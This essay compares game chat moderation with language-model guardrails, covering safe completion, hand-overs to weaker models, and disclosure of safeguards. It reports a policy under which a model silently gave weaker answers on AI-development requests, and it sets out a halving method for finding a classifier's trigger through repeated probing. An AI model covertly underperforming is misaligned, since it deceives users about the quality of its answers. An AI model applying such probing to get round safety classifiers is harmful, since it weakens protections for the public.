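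At first the groups found it hard to think of anything but punishment, and then they rejected most of the punishments they thought of. One player expected people to return from a short time-out "even more malicious". Grouping abusive players together seemed likely to make their behavior worse. The groups preferred encouragement and help with calming down, especially from a character in the game. One player said, "if I heard Spiderman saying, chill out, you bet I'm chilling out".

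The players considered rewriting more invasive than blocking, but they liked one version of it. When a player typed an insult, their character would tell the team something like "top-laner is not happy right now" (a top-laner plays in one part of the map). Perhaps this felt more acceptable because the character reports the player's mood, whereas an ordinary rewrite puts new words under the player's name.

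The group was small, and many of its members were studying game design or a related subject. They were also imagining these features, not using them. Some said a reminder from Spider-Man might be charming at first but maddening when repeated, and wanted to be able to turn it off.

### What happens to a flagged request to a language model

The main responses to a match in language model systems are to refuse, give a partial answer, stop mid-answer or pass the request to a weaker model. The table compares what an honest user and an attacker get from each.

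| Response | Honest user, after a wrong flag | Attacker, after a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer, perhaps a reason | A sign that this wording failed |
| Partial answer | General information without the details | The same general information |
| Stop in mid-answer | The beginning of an answer | The beginning, and a clue to what triggered the stop |
| Weaker model | A complete answer, perhaps a worse one | Whatever the weaker model is able and willing to provide |

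#### Partial answers

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an approach it calls safe completion, which rewards answers that are both safe and helpful. It teaches the model to answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a short reason and alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. On prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than that of o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. On malicious prompts, it was 10 points higher. Human reviewers also judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

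The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Some of this difference may come from GPT-5's other improvements, but in the controlled test of two otherwise matching models, human reviewers also rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe.

That test also found that helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of the gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 but allows a refusal with safety advice to score 2. The gain therefore shows that the model wrote something more useful than "I can't help with that", but not that it gave malicious users much of what they wanted.

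#### Handing the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. AI Dungeon had passed flagged requests to other models since 2021, but Anthropic did so because Opus 4.8 was less dangerous. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would see a notice each time.

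A wrong flag does less harm when it leads to a hand-over instead of a refusal, so a developer can flag more requests. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the formula for weighing the two, w / (w + m), gives a threshold of 1%. If a hand-over harms an honest user only a tenth as much as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. This helps to explain why Anthropic was willing to start with classifiers that caught almost every biology question. A wrong hand-over still harms a biologist who needs the stronger model, and small harms add up over many wrong flags.

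Handing over to a weaker model also makes sense only if the harm depends on the model's ability. A weaker model may be unable to design a dangerous virus, but it can write an insult or a sexual scene involving a child just as easily. For those harms, the weaker model needs to refuse too.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how the system works for two newer models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A label on the reply shows which model wrote it, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can cause a switch to the weaker model.

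### Retraining a model, punishing a player

League of Legends had 67 million players in 2016, and most of its abuse came from people who rarely offended. Riot had to persuade them one at a time, while new players kept arriving. A language model developer can retrain one model and change what it writes for everyone. Judging by the human reviewers' ratings in OpenAI's controlled test, a guardrail behind the model trained on safe completion would have had about a quarter less unsafe text to catch.

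AI companies can retrain a model to produce fewer violations, whereas a game company's closest equivalent is a warning that players can ignore. But retraining can make the model refuse too much, and it doesn't remove the need for a guardrail, because attackers can look for requests that the new model still answers badly.

AI companies also punish users, which makes sense when someone keeps trying to get dangerous help. It makes less sense when the model is at fault, as when AI Dungeon banned people over text the model had written. Anthropic uses a milder penalty to disrupt coordinated attacks, charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything. It limits these charges to the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but an honest user wrongly flagged in one of them still pays for a refusal.

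### Changing someone's words without asking

When Roblox rewrites a message, other players see the sender's name on words the sender didn't choose. Most people probably wouldn't mind losing "tf" from "Hurry tf up!". But a rewrite can also make a furious player sound calm, or turn an objection into mild agreement. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* warns that governments could use the same method to make political speech more conformist, perhaps without telling the writer.

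Roblox's version partly guards against this because it notifies everyone and currently changes only profanity. It would be closer to consent if players could choose between a rewrite and a block. Players could also be shown the new wording before it is sent, though a fast game may not leave time for a preview.

Software can rewrite a language model's draft without misrepresenting anyone's opinion, because nobody has said it yet. For example, it can replace a dangerous paragraph with a general one before the user sees it. The user's consent does matter when the model edits their own letter or novel. If it softens a character's threats without telling them, they may publish words they wouldn't have approved.

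Readers can be misled even when no speaker's consent is at stake. Someone who asks for the best available answer needs to know if the system has deliberately given a worse one. Anthropic encountered this problem with Fable 5.

### How much to explain

Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed that some invisible safeguards could make answers less effective when users asked for help developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. One of them, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage".

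Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

Anthropic had a serious argument for keeping safeguards invisible. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It added that invisible safeguards could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner.

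Suppose an attacker's request has 32 parts and only one of them triggers the classifier. If the system shows a clear notice whenever the classifier is triggered, the attacker can submit half the parts, see whether the notice appears, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger. This finds the trigger in five attempts, since 2^5 = 32. If the system instead silently weakens its answers, the attacker has to judge the quality of each one, which may require expertise they lack.

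Roblox players can see from the hash marks which attempts the chat filter blocked, so they probe it by trial and error even without an explanation. Withholding the reason for a refusal therefore gives only limited protection if users can still see the refusal.

Riot's reform cards are the best evidence for explaining penalties to players. The share of punished players who avoided another penalty rose when Riot showed them what they had written, and rose again when Riot showed them quickly. Other changes may account for part of the improvement, but players will find it hard to follow a rule if they don't know which of their messages broke it. Kotaku Australia describes a later card that showed the penalty, the reason and the relevant chat immediately after a match.

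Such a card is less useful for probing the filter than a row of hash marks, because each test brings the player a penalty. A refused chatbot request often carries no penalty, and the user can edit it and try again at once. Anthropic's help page recommends editing a flagged message, which helps attackers as well as students who worded a question clumsily. Charging for refused requests, or taking an account's record into account, penalizes repeated attempts without hiding the reason for a refusal from everyone.

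An explanation can state which rule applied without revealing what triggered the classifier. A pharmacist who reads "This request concerns toxicology" learns why the model changed and whether to apply for verified access, while an attacker learns much less than they would from a highlighted phrase. Highlighting the phrase is usually safer in a game, because the player already knows which word is rude and one more insult does little harm.

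Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its classifiers, but people can't report an intervention they don't know about. It was therefore hard for anyone outside the company to check the claim that the invisible safeguards had very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.
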